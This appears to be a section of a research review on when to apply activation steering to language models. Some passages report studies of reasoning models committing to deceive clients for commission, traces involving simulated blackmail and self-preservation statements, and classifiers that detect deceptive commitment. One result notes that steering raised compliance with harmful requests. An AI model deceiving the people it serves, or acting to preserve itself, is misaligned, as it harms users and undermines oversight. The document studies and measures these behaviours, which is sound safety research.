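In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing timing directly by steering for only one step and varying its position. They wanted models to reason step by step on grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) even when the prompt asked for only the answer. They took their steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the prompt asked for reasoning.

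Steering at the first step raised accuracy almost as much as a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for the reasoning prompt. On Gemma-3-4B, steering ten features together raised it from 8.4% to 74.0%, compared with 78.1%. In an example from the Llama model, the most likely first token changed from an answer-like symbol or number to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. Since this steering changes the first generated token, it must act at the last prompt token, as one-token Prefix Steering does.

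He and colleagues then applied the steering at later steps on the Llama model. Steering earlier was consistently better. With a single feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step and soon approached zero, while with the ten top-ranked features it faded gradually.

The unsteered answers averaged only 17 tokens, though, and some ended after about three, so steering at step five often had no text left to affect. Even in a longer answer, the model might already have written the number. The behavioural shift here, from reasoning to a bare answer, happens within the first token or two, so step one is at the shift and later steps are mostly after it. The result is decent evidence that steering at a shift works better than steering after it, but it provides little evidence on whether token 5 is a better place to steer than token 50 when both come before the shift. Restricting the comparison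 to answers that were still unfinished at each step would help, as would a task in which the choice comes later.

The choice of features may have steepened the decline. He et al. chose them by their activity at the first generation step. In unsteered responses, these features peak early and then drop off, so steering late activates them when they would normally be inactive. The effect of steering ten features declined more slowly, which suggests that a broader intervention can partly make up for a late start.

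The choice of vector can matter as much as when it is applied. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues also steered the first step with the difference between average activations with and without the reasoning prompt. Accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 34.5% without steering and 60.0% with the selected features. Someone who tested only the average-difference vector might have concluded that steering the first step has no effect.

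### Fading strength and random positions

Instead of stopping abruptly, steering can start strong and fade. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used this on Gemma-2 models, also to bring out step-by-step reasoning in mathematics. The strength at step $t$ was

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k}$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls from 400 to 50 after two tokens and to about 3 after eight, so in effect only the first few tokens are steered. A constant strength of 600 made the smaller model repeat "Since" endlessly, and a constant 200 kept some accuracy but did worse than fading. Fading slowly, with $k$ at 1 or 2, also did worse than fading with $k$ at 3 or 4.

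Fading steering helped almost exactly as much as adding one word to the prompt. The 9-billion-parameter model answered 22.3% of the GSM8K problems correctly without steering, 49.1% with fading steering and 48.7% when Xie appended the word "to" to the prompt. On the smaller model, the word "Since" did about as well as steering. This fits the idea that early steering works here by changing how the solution begins, and the model then continues from that opening. Eight worked examples in the prompt did far better than either method, reaching 69.6% on the larger model.

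In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with a fixed probability, independently of the others, rather than treating early tokens as special. They steered continuations to be less toxic or to express fear or sadness. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For the two emotions, it took about 70% of the tokens to reach three quarters of the full effect. In the toxicity experiment on Gemma-2 2B, steering fewer tokens also kept the text more fluent, with lower perplexity and less repetition.

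They compared this with steering a block of the first 32 or 64 tokens, and the random schedule had the larger effect at the same nominal probability. That comparison is misleading because the block schedule uses a single coin flip for the whole sequence, so at a probability of 0.5, half the runs receive no steering. The other half are steered only within the block. An appendix reports the share of generated tokens that each schedule steered on Gemma-2 2B, which allows a fairer comparison.

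| Schedule | Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, probability 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 tokens, probability 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Random, probability 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 tokens, probability 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random, probability 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

At similar shares, the early block is level with the random schedule or slightly ahead, although the gaps are no larger than about one and a half times the reported standard deviations. At lower probabilities, where the block schedule leaves most runs alone, the random schedule usually does better on toxicity. Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that neither schedule is better across the board. (Their definition places the block at the start of the prompt, but the shares they report fit the first 32 or 64 tokens of a 128-token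 response.)

The results differ much more clearly between the two tasks than between the schedules. Steering only early tokens, 27% of the total, gave 87% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering 87% of tokens, but only 28% of the gain for fear. Expressing fear evidently benefits from continued steering in a way that avoiding toxicity does not, at least at this strength. The strength may partly explain the difference, because Eshraghi and colleagues set it for full steering and used it for every schedule. In a separate test on fear, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so stronger early steering might close some of the gap.

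A plausible reason for the difference is that some behaviours depend on one choice near the start, while others have to be renewed in every sentence. Refusing a request and reasoning step by step belong to the first kind. Writing in lower case seems to belong to the second, and Xie kept the strength constant for such formatting tasks. With constant steering along a difference of average activations, the share of responses entirely in lower case rose from 0% to 95.6%. But Xie adopted the constant schedule from earlier work and did not compare it with a fading one, so steering only briefly might have been enough. Zhu and Zhu's results also count against a neat division, since politeness and sentiment are qualities of a whole reply, yet short prefixes often controlled them well. To test the idea, one could require lower case throughout a long answer, steer only the first five tokens, and see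 how far into the text capitals return.

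## Finding the point where a reasoning model commits

The experiments so far steered at fixed places, such as the last prompt token or the first 32 tokens of a response, and did not measure where in each run the behaviour shifted. Comparing steering before, at and after a shift requires that measurement. Merrill and Srivastava measured these shifts on a large scale in reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. Their method extends *Thought Anchors* (2025), which resampled traces sentence by sentence to find the sentences that most influence the answer.

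### Resampling from a fixed beginning

Merrill and Srivastava built five environments in which deceiving someone pays. In one, the model plays a financial adviser whose goal is to earn as much commission as possible. The client is cautious and close to retirement, and the adviser sees a menu like this one:

| Product | Expected return | Volatility | Adviser's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash ladder | 0.20% | 0.20% | $0 |
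| Municipal bond | 0.35% | 0.90% | $120 |
| Structured note | 0.15% | 2.60% | $3,500 |

The client sees only rough ratings of risk and liquidity, and can either follow the advice or pay for an audit. If the client chooses the audit, the adviser earns nothing. At the 40% audit probability given in the prompt, the adviser earns an average of $2,100 for recommending the note and $72 for recommending the bond. The software labels any recommendation of the note as deceptive because the note is the worst product for the client on both return and volatility, though the prompt never asks for deception.

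The other environments are a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. In all five, the label comes from the rules rather than a judge's opinion, so it is consistent but doesn't account for intent. In the maze, every recommendation off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the map.

The search for a commitment point then goes as follows:

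1. Run the model several times from the same situation, and keep one honest and one deceptive trace.
2. Fix the text of a trace up to a chosen sentence, sample 50 continuations, and compute the share that end in deception.
3. In a deceptive trace, find the earliest sentence after which this share exceeds 0.5, halving the search range each time.
4. Find the two neighbouring tested sentences with the largest rise between them, and test the sentence midway. Do this eight times.
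5. Call a sentence a commitment point if it changes the share by more than 0.3 on its own.

This requires testing 14 or 15 sentences per trace, out of an average of 43 to 70 depending on the model. In one adviser trace, the reasoning goes back and forth between the client's interests and the commission until the commitment point, which is the sentence that concludes the adviser should recommend "Option 2", the high-commission product.

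Merrill and Srivastava tested smaller samples against estimates from 100 continuations. With 50 continuations, they found the jump within one sentence of the same place in 94.4% of cases, and with 10, in 74.0%. Some of the agreement at 50 arises because those continuations were drawn from the same 100. They also showed excerpts from deceptive traces to paid readers. A majority of readers expected deception in 26.1% of examples when the excerpt stopped just before the commitment point, and in 78.7% when it included that point.

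### Late points, and traces without one

The full collection has 100,000 traces from four open-weight models, half of them honest and half deceptive.

| Model | Deceptive traces with an abrupt rise | Average position of the rise | Honest traces with an abrupt fall | Average position of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
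| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

When a deceptive trace has an abrupt shift, more than half of the reasoning usually comes before it. This leaves plenty of room to steer in advance, but an engineer who steers only the opening tokens stops long before the shift. Its average position varies considerably between environments, from 47.5% of the way through for GPT-OSS-20B selling cars to 80.7% for Qwen-14B negotiating a job offer.

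In three of the four models, most deceptive traces have no abrupt point. Some may rise gradually, in steps too small to count as abrupt, and others may start too high to rise much. A trace that starts with a deception probability of 0.8 can rise by only 0.2, so it can't jump by 0.3 unless it falls first, whereas an honest trace from the same start has to fall by 0.8. A model that leans towards deception from the start should therefore show few abrupt rises and many abrupt falls. GPT-OSS-20B fits this description, most clearly as the financial adviser, with abrupt rises in 2.2% of deceptive traces and abrupt falls in 78.6% of honest ones. Qwen-7B in the maze shows the opposite pattern, with abrupt rises in 81.8% of deceptive traces and abrupt falls in 1.6% of honest ones.

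The two explanations have different implications for when to steer. If deception was already likely when the reasoning began, the shift happened in the prompt, and steering during the reasoning is an attempt to reverse it. If the probability of deception rose gradually, there is no single sentence at which to steer, and an engineer would presumably have to steer for longer.

A model can shift towards an answer gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the first part of each trace into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations, repeating this for longer and longer parts. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually and seldom jumped at any one sentence.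 The early sentences were slightly biased, and each made further biased sentences more likely.

The late average positions also depend on which situations Merrill and Srivastava kept. They needed an honest and a deceptive trace from the same starting point, so they left out situations in which every sampled run ended the same way. This excluded any decision that the prompt had already settled, which partly reconciles their results with reports of very early decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from the activations, before the model had generated any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering along the direction used for this prediction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also flipped answers by steering along a direction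 found before the reasoning began, but it leaves open whether that direction represents a decision already made. *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, read the activations at four points along the trace and found that the decision formed late.

An outcome can also be predictable before it is fixed. If a model deceives in 80% of runs from one prompt and 20% from another, a classifier that sees only the prompt will be right 80% of the time, even though the outcome can still change during the reasoning. Early steering can therefore work well even when the model commits late. He and colleagues found that early steering works well for step-by-step reasoning, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found the same for safety.

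### Forcing an answer instead of resampling

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a method that needs less compute on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They placed the boundary at the sentence with the largest rise in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the task, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's traces.

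Forcing an answer and resampling continuations measure different things. Halfway through a long but routine calculation, a model forced to answer would probably be wrong, even though nearly all of its natural continuations might end correctly. Resampling would then place the commitment earlier than forcing would. Scalena and colleagues also discarded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which removes the earliest decisions.

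They came closer than anyone else here to comparing interventions before and after a boundary. On competition mathematics, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to five and then forced an answer. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 27% of runs before the boundary and 72% after.

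The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than timing. In the "before" condition, Scalena and colleagues also cut the trace off at the boundary, so the model had no later sentences where it could catch the altered numbers. In the "after" condition, the whole derivation of the answer remained intact. A fairer test would alter the early numbers and let the model rewrite everything after them. Altering numbers in the text is also a much cruder intervention than steering, so the result is weak evidence of how much steering would be needed before or after the boundary.

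### Recognising commitment as it happens

Resampling is far too slow to use on a live conversation. Merrill and Srivastava took about six weeks on 24 GPUs to locate the commitment points. They therefore trained classifiers on four environments to recognise commitment points from a single run, and tested them on the fifth. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random commitment point above a random other sentence, so 0.5 is chance.

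| Information given to the classifier | Score for deceptive commitment, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Words of the current sentence | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Activations at the end of the sentence | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Attention patterns | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Attention patterns and compressed activations | 0.70 to 0.76 |

The words are useless in a new environment because the words associated with deceit differ between environments, with "commission" and "risk" in one and "conceal" in another. Attention patterns carry over better, especially changes from one sentence to the next in how strongly the model attends to the sentence it has just written.

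Even the best of these scores, 0.755 for Qwen-7B, would produce many false alarms. If the classifier's outputs follow bell curves of equal width at commitment points and elsewhere, a threshold that catches half of the commitment points would also flag about 16% of other sentences, or about seven in a trace of 43 sentences. The real number could be lower, because the tested sentences were concentrated near changes and ordinary sentences may be easier to rule out.

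The classifier also detects the shift only after the committing sentence is complete, so acting at the shift itself would require deleting that sentence and generating it again. The classifiers that Scalena and colleagues trained were late too. On gpt-oss-20b, with problems like those in training, they fired exactly at the boundary in 27% of traces and within two sentences of it in 92%. Methods that start steering when they detect a change will have the same delay unless they can use an earlier warning sign.

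### What changing the attention heads did

The separate attention computations within a layer are called heads. To find out which heads matter for deceptive commitment, Merrill and Srivastava kept the text before a commitment point fixed and continued it with either a deceptive or an honest sentence. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence while replacing the outputs of selected heads with those recorded on the honest one, a method called patching. They chose the heads using only the card game, selecting 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total.

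Patching reduced the average probability per token of the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other environments. Patching randomly chosen heads had much less effect, reducing it by at most about 31%. A stricter control patched the selected heads with recordings from unrelated deceptive sentences. Outside the card game, this control reduced the probability by about 20% in the three distilled models, compared with 31% to 53% for honest recordings. In GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the probability by 69.1%, compared with 77.3% for honest recordings, so most of the effect in that model came from disturbing the heads rather than from what the honest recordings contained.

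These percentages show that one particular sentence became less likely. They are not deception rates, because the model might still have deceived the client with different wording.

Merrill and Srivastava measured the deception rate only for steering, on Qwen-7B. They subtracted the average output of the selected heads on deceptive commitment sentences from the average on honest ones, and added the difference to the first 50 generated tokens, which is two or three sentences. They began steering just before the commitment point, in ten traces per environment where deception was already likely. The deception rate fell in every environment, from an average of 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this reduction as a lower bound, since the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops.

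Work by Macar and colleagues on simulated blackmail gives that explanation some support. They removed a sentence by resampling from that position, and counted how many removals it took before its content stopped reappearing later in the trace. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals and had hardly any influence on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan took more removals and had more influence. A short burst of steering may therefore block a sentence that commits the model to a decision, but the same content may return a few sentences later.

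Merrill and Srivastava did not compare steering before and after the commitment point. We don't know whether the same 50 tokens of steering would have had a larger effect ten sentences earlier, or a smaller one if they had started after the committing sentence. We also don't know how strong the steering would have to be to bring the rate down to 51.9% once a trace has committed. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with their data, because the commitment points are already marked.

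Whoever runs this experiment will have to choose the measure carefully. The fall from 63.0% to 51.9% cuts the odds of deception by about 37%. If the rate after a commitment point were 95%, the same cut in the odds would lower it only to about 92%. Late steering would then look four times weaker in percentage points, despite having the same effect on the odds. Comparing the steering strengths needed to reach a common target avoids this problem.

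### Agents that settle early

An agent that searches for information can settle on an interpretation long before it answers. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this by having Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each with search tools and measuring how similar its activations were across runs at the same step. On questions where the activations were more similar at step 4, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of −0.35).

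Unlike a jump in one trace, this kind of commitment is convergence across runs, and it seems to happen mainly because the runs retrieved the same documents. The correlation disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for overlap in the retrieved text. Similarity also failed to separate questions the agent answered correctly from those it consistently got wrong, so it measures the agent's stability but not its accuracy.

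They also tried to induce commitment by instructing the agent at step 3 to settle on a strategy. This reduced the variability in the number of steps by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length. The 15% reduction compared with the ordinary agent was not statistically significant after correction, and accuracy did not improve.

Mehta and Datta's steering pilot covered only five questions. At step 4 they added a vector that pointed from questions with variable runs towards questions with stable, accurate ones. Variability fell on two questions (from 0.31 to 0.18 and from 0.27 to 0.12) and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three, and the steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning. They suggest that step 4 may have been too late, since the instruction had acted from step 3, but they didn't try the vector at step 3. The problem may instead be the vector itself, though five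 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right. A similar vector they examined pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between easy and hard questions, so they may have been steering perceived difficulty.

### Making a model reconsider

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "But" just after reaching an answer, then recheck it. Steering this behavior, called backtracking, is a direct way to make a model commit sooner or to undo its commitment. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied backtracking in three models with 32 billion parameters. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer.

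To build a steering vector, Cheng and colleagues asked the model after each proposal how confident it was, from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence. They then steered only the last token of a proposal. On Qwen 3 32B, at proposals the model had been about to question, steering towards confidence lowered the probability of a backtracking word from 83% to about 13%. At final proposals, steering away from confidence at the same strength raised it from 6% to about 61%. The two changes are similar in size when measured in odds, so neither direction was clearly harder.

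Steering changed the next word much more than it changed the decision to stop reasoning. A model can write "Wait" and then confirm the answer it already had. Steering towards confidence raised the share of runs that ended their reasoning within 128 tokens by only 16 percentage points. After steering away from confidence, about 70% of runs still finished within 256 tokens.

Cheng and colleagues also steered continuously at low strength, either from the start of the reasoning or after a delay of 5,000 tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, steering from the start shortened responses by 8% to 20%, and delayed steering shortened them by 3% to 10%. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points with steering from the start and changed by −0.7 to +0.4 points with delayed steering. They suggest that extra confidence is harmful early in the reasoning, when the model still needs to revise important steps.

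But many responses on the easier benchmarks ended before 5,000 tokens, so they were never steered in the delayed condition. The AIME 2026 competition problems allow a fairer comparison because their responses were 12,000 to 16,000 tokens long. The table gives the reduction as a share of the tokens that steering could affect, calculated from the average response lengths.

| Model | Steering from the start | Steering after 5,000 tokens |
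|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7% | 12% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 19% | 18% |

By this rough measure, late steering was as effective as early steering. With the delay, accuracy on these problems was higher on Olmo (79.2% against 75.8%) and lower on the distilled model (58.3% against 60.8%), but each gap amounts to only a few answers, too few to show whether the delay protected accuracy.

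Although the models backtracked more, they did not correct many more wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals on questions that the model had answered correctly in some run. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was 16% to 17% without steering and 18% to 19% with steering away from confidence. Pooled over the three models, that is 121 of 744 continuations without steering and 136 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Steering also made the models abandon correct answers slightly more often, in 73 of 652 continuations instead of 58.

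*ChainSearch* (2026) found much the same on an artificial search task. Steering at various points in the reasoning changed how often the model backtracked and how long it reasoned, but larger interventions improved some answers and made others worse. How a model responds to a steering vector also depends on its training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning model derived from it backtrack, but did not do so in the base model.

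## Letting the model's current state decide when and how hard to steer

Nearly all the steering described so far followed a plan fixed before the run, which control engineers call open-loop control. A heating timer works this way. In closed-loop control, the controller measures the system as it runs and adjusts its input according to the gap between the measurement and a target, as a thermostat does. A closed-loop steering method would leave the model alone while its behaviour is acceptable and intervene when it isn't. It would therefore act at or after a shift in behaviour, unless its measurement gave an early warning.

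The methods differ mainly in what they measure. Zhu and Zhu compared two adaptive rules with short fixed schedules. One rule computes the next-token probabilities with and without steering and steers weakly where they hardly differ, which requires extra passes through the network. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, and steers harder when the probe's score is low. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each number in the activation, and steers only those whose current values look more like the unwanted concept than the wanted one. Capping activations along a persona direction is also closed-loop, since the cap acts only when an activation passes a limit. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that feedback improved the trade-off between steering a robot's behaviour and completing its task, although the best controller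 needed separate training for each task.

### Feedback across layers

The standard closed-loop controller in engineering is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, used all three to compute steering vectors, a method they call PID Steering:

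$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\,\big(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

The error $r(k)$ is the average activation on texts with the wanted behaviour minus the average on texts without it, $u(k)$ is the resulting steering vector, and the three $K$s are adjustable gains. Suppose the error along one direction is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 at three successive steps, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third step the terms are 0.7, 0.18 and −0.005, and the controller adds their sum, 0.875.

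In PID Steering, the steps $k$ are layers of the network, not tokens of the text. The feedback happens while the engineer builds the vectors, one layer after another. The errors are averages over a training set, so they contain no information about the response in progress. If the method then adds those vectors in the usual way, every prompt and every token gets the same ones. PID Steering is open-loop with respect to the text, so its results don't show whether to steer before or after a shift.

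Its theory is still useful for understanding what feedback can add. Nguyen and colleagues show that several common methods, including adding a difference of average activations, amount to proportional control. Such a controller leaves some error whenever something keeps disturbing the system. In one dimension, their model of the error is

$$e(k+1) = a\,\big(e(k) - u(k)\big) + w$$

where $a$ is the share of a difference that a layer passes on and $w$ is the disturbance. Take $a = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$. With $u = 0.5e$, the error settles at 0.18, and even with $u = e$ it settles at 0.1. An integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so it can settle only when the error is zero and the accumulated push of 0.11 exactly cancels the disturbance.

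In a real network, the integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that steering at that layer can reach. It also tends to overshoot, which the derivative term reduces. Using a linear approximation of each layer, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded if the gains are small enough. They show the error settling in an untrained network with 150 layers and in a small Qwen model. Ordinary models the size of that Qwen model have only a few dozen layers, so an error has fewer layers in which to settle.

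In practice, PID Steering improved only modestly on proportional control. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, a classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma-2 2B's continuations as toxic without steering, 0.68% with the best proportional method and 0.51% with PID Steering. On Llama 3 8B the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. On both models, the two steering methods differed by no more than the reported spread over ten runs. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 53.1% to 51.3% on Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% on Llama. PID Steering was also slightly better at making models comply with harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-14B it succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 90.4% for a plain difference of averages.

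### Choosing tokens one at a time

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used feedback to choose which tokens to steer. They kept the steering vector and its strength constant and varied only the rule for choosing tokens, called a gate. Every gate had the same budget, meaning the share of tokens it could steer. They reused the two models and three tasks (reducing toxicity, increasing fear and increasing sadness) from their earlier work on random steering.

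Their two new gates read the activation at the 16th layer just before any steering there, and compute its alignment, which is how far it points in the wanted direction. The simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers every token whose alignment is below a threshold. The second, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. It computes the error $e_t$, the target alignment minus the current one in standard deviations, and keeps a running average $\bar e_t$ of that error:

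$$\bar e_t = 0.8\,\bar e_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + 1.0\,e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t$$

CLABS limits $p_t$ to the range from 0 to 1 and steers the token with that probability. Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted the constant $p_0$ until the gate used its budget.

For comparison, they built two gates that steer when the model is uncertain about the next word. These gates run one step late because the model computes its next-token distribution after the last layer, when the 16th layer has already processed the current token. The gates therefore use the previous distribution, from which the current token was sampled. A second pass through the network for each token would remove the lag but roughly double the computation.

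A running average introduces a delay of its own. If the error jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average after $n$ tokens is $1 - 0.8^n$:

| Tokens since the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The average crosses 0.5 at the fourth token. A gate that used only the average would respond weakly to the first few tokens after a shift, which may be the ones that matter most. CLABS largely avoids this problem because it gives the current error five times the weight of the average. Before the limits apply, the jump raises its steering probability by 1.04 at the first token and eventually by 1.20, so 87% of the response is immediate. This weighting also makes the memory weak, so an error of the same size that changed sign at every token would still produce a response of about 1.02.

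Removing parts of the controller confirmed that the current token matters more than the history. The test used Gemma, and every version of the controller steered half the tokens to reduce toxicity. Without steering, the model's perplexity was 8.4.

| What sets the steering probability | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant probability) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
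| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Responding to the current error alone gave three quarters of the total improvement over a constant probability. The remaining quarter, 0.03, is only slightly larger than the spread between runs (0.02).

At matched budgets, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than the random and uncertainty gates did on all three tasks and both models. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times as large as that of the other two gates. CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering on fear and sadness while steering about half the tokens. Random steering had needed about 70% of the tokens to achieve three quarters of the effect.

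Both gates also did less damage. Eshraghi and colleagues gave Gemma 200 ordinary instructions while steering it away from toxicity, and had another language model choose between the steered and unsteered answers.

| Tokens steered | Steered answer preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 |
| All | 43.2% | 41.2 |
| Half, at random | 50.1% | 30.2 |
| Half, where the model is most uncertain | 54.0% | 28.1 |
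| Half, chosen by CFP | 57.1% | 24.5 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 56.2% | 23.9 |

Steering towards fear was harder to combine with helpful answers. With half the tokens steered, the judge preferred the answers under CFP in 46.9% of cases and those under CLABS in 44.6%, compared with 38.4% under full steering.

These comparisons omit the obvious baseline of steering only a block of early tokens, which gave most of the toxicity reduction in the group's earlier experiments on Gemma. Steering based on the model's state may or may not do better, since Zhu and Zhu's adaptive rules did not consistently improve on steering short prefixes. Feedback has a better chance of helping with fear, where early steering was much less effective.

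Low alignment at one token doesn't necessarily mean that the model's behaviour is shifting there. The gates may just be picking out words on which this vector has a larger effect. Linking the two would require resampling continuations around the chosen tokens and checking whether the likely outcome was changing there.

A closed loop can also oscillate, with each correction overshooting and causing another. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS is stable for a range of gains, assuming that alignment responds linearly to steering and that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. But with a gain of 1.0, the probability goes from 0 to 1 over roughly one standard deviation of alignment. If alignment follows a bell curve with the spread measured in calibration, at most 38% of tokens fall within that range. For the rest, the probability is 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't apply.

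### From refusal to constructive help

A controller can also change what it steers towards as a response develops. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make models refuse harmful requests and then offer a safe alternative, whereas Llama 3.1 8B usually gives only a short refusal. It uses two steering vectors. The refusal vector is the difference in average activations between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. The alternative vector is the difference between refusals with an explanation and bare refusals, minus its overlap with the refusal vector.

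AltSteer reads the model's state once, at the end of the prompt. If the activation points towards refusal on average across all layers, it switches the steering on. From then on, the strengths follow a fixed schedule:

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = 1.5\left(1 - \sqrt{i/512}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = 1.0\left(1 + \sqrt{i/512}\right)$$

where $i$ is the number of the generation step and 512 is the maximum length of the response. The decision to steer thus depends on the model's state, but the staging is open-loop.

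Kwon and colleagues tracked the refusal alignment of Llama's activations over 200 harmful prompts, measured before steering at each step. It began at about 0.08 to 0.10 while the model wrote openings such as "I can't provide", crossed zero near step 25, and settled around −0.05 as phrases such as "However, I can provide information on" appeared. The formulas make the two strengths equal at about step 20, close to the crossing. But the refusal strength at step 25 is still 78% of its initial value, so the alignment changed much faster than the schedule. Part of the drop may reflect the end of the refusal sentence. Tracking the same prompts with constant strengths would show how much of the drop the schedule causes. Kwon and colleagues do not present the pattern as causal proof.

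Their comparison of schedules on Llama is more informative about timing. The table gives the percentage of responses that both refused and offered an alternative, on two sets of 100 harmful prompts. All the steered versions ran without the gate.

| Schedule | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16 | 13 |
| Refusal vector fades, alternative vector grows (AltSteer) | 96 | 80 |
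| The reverse | 79 | 72 |
| Constant strengths | 83 | 53 |
| Refusal vector for the first sentence, then only the alternative vector | 11 | 12 |
| Strengths set by the current refusal alignment | 97 | 83 |

Only one schedule did no better than no steering, and it withheld the alternative vector until the first sentence was complete. Every other schedule, including the reverse one, applied the alternative vector from the first token. This suggests that steering towards an alternative has to begin before the model has completed a bare refusal. One likely reason is that such refusals are short, so the response may be nearly over by the time the vector switches. Steering only towards refusal during the first sentence also makes a bare refusal more likely.

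Closed-loop staging (last row) beat the fixed schedule by one response on the first set and three on the second. With 100 prompts in each set, these margins are not evidence of a real difference. A fixed schedule may be enough when every response should follow the same course.

Offering more alternatives also gave the model more chances to include harmful details. Across four benchmarks, steering raised the share of Llama's responses that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%, and the share of those alternatives that contained harmful information from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all responses that offered a harmful alternative, which was about 2% before steering and 13% after. With the alternative vector alone, that proportion would be about 17%.

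### The costs and benefits of waiting

The best argument for waiting is that most runs need no steering, and steering the wrong ones can severely harm performance. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, CAST, an earlier method that steers when one layer's activation passes a threshold, misclassified many mathematics questions as harmful. Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST, compared with 74.3% under AltSteer.

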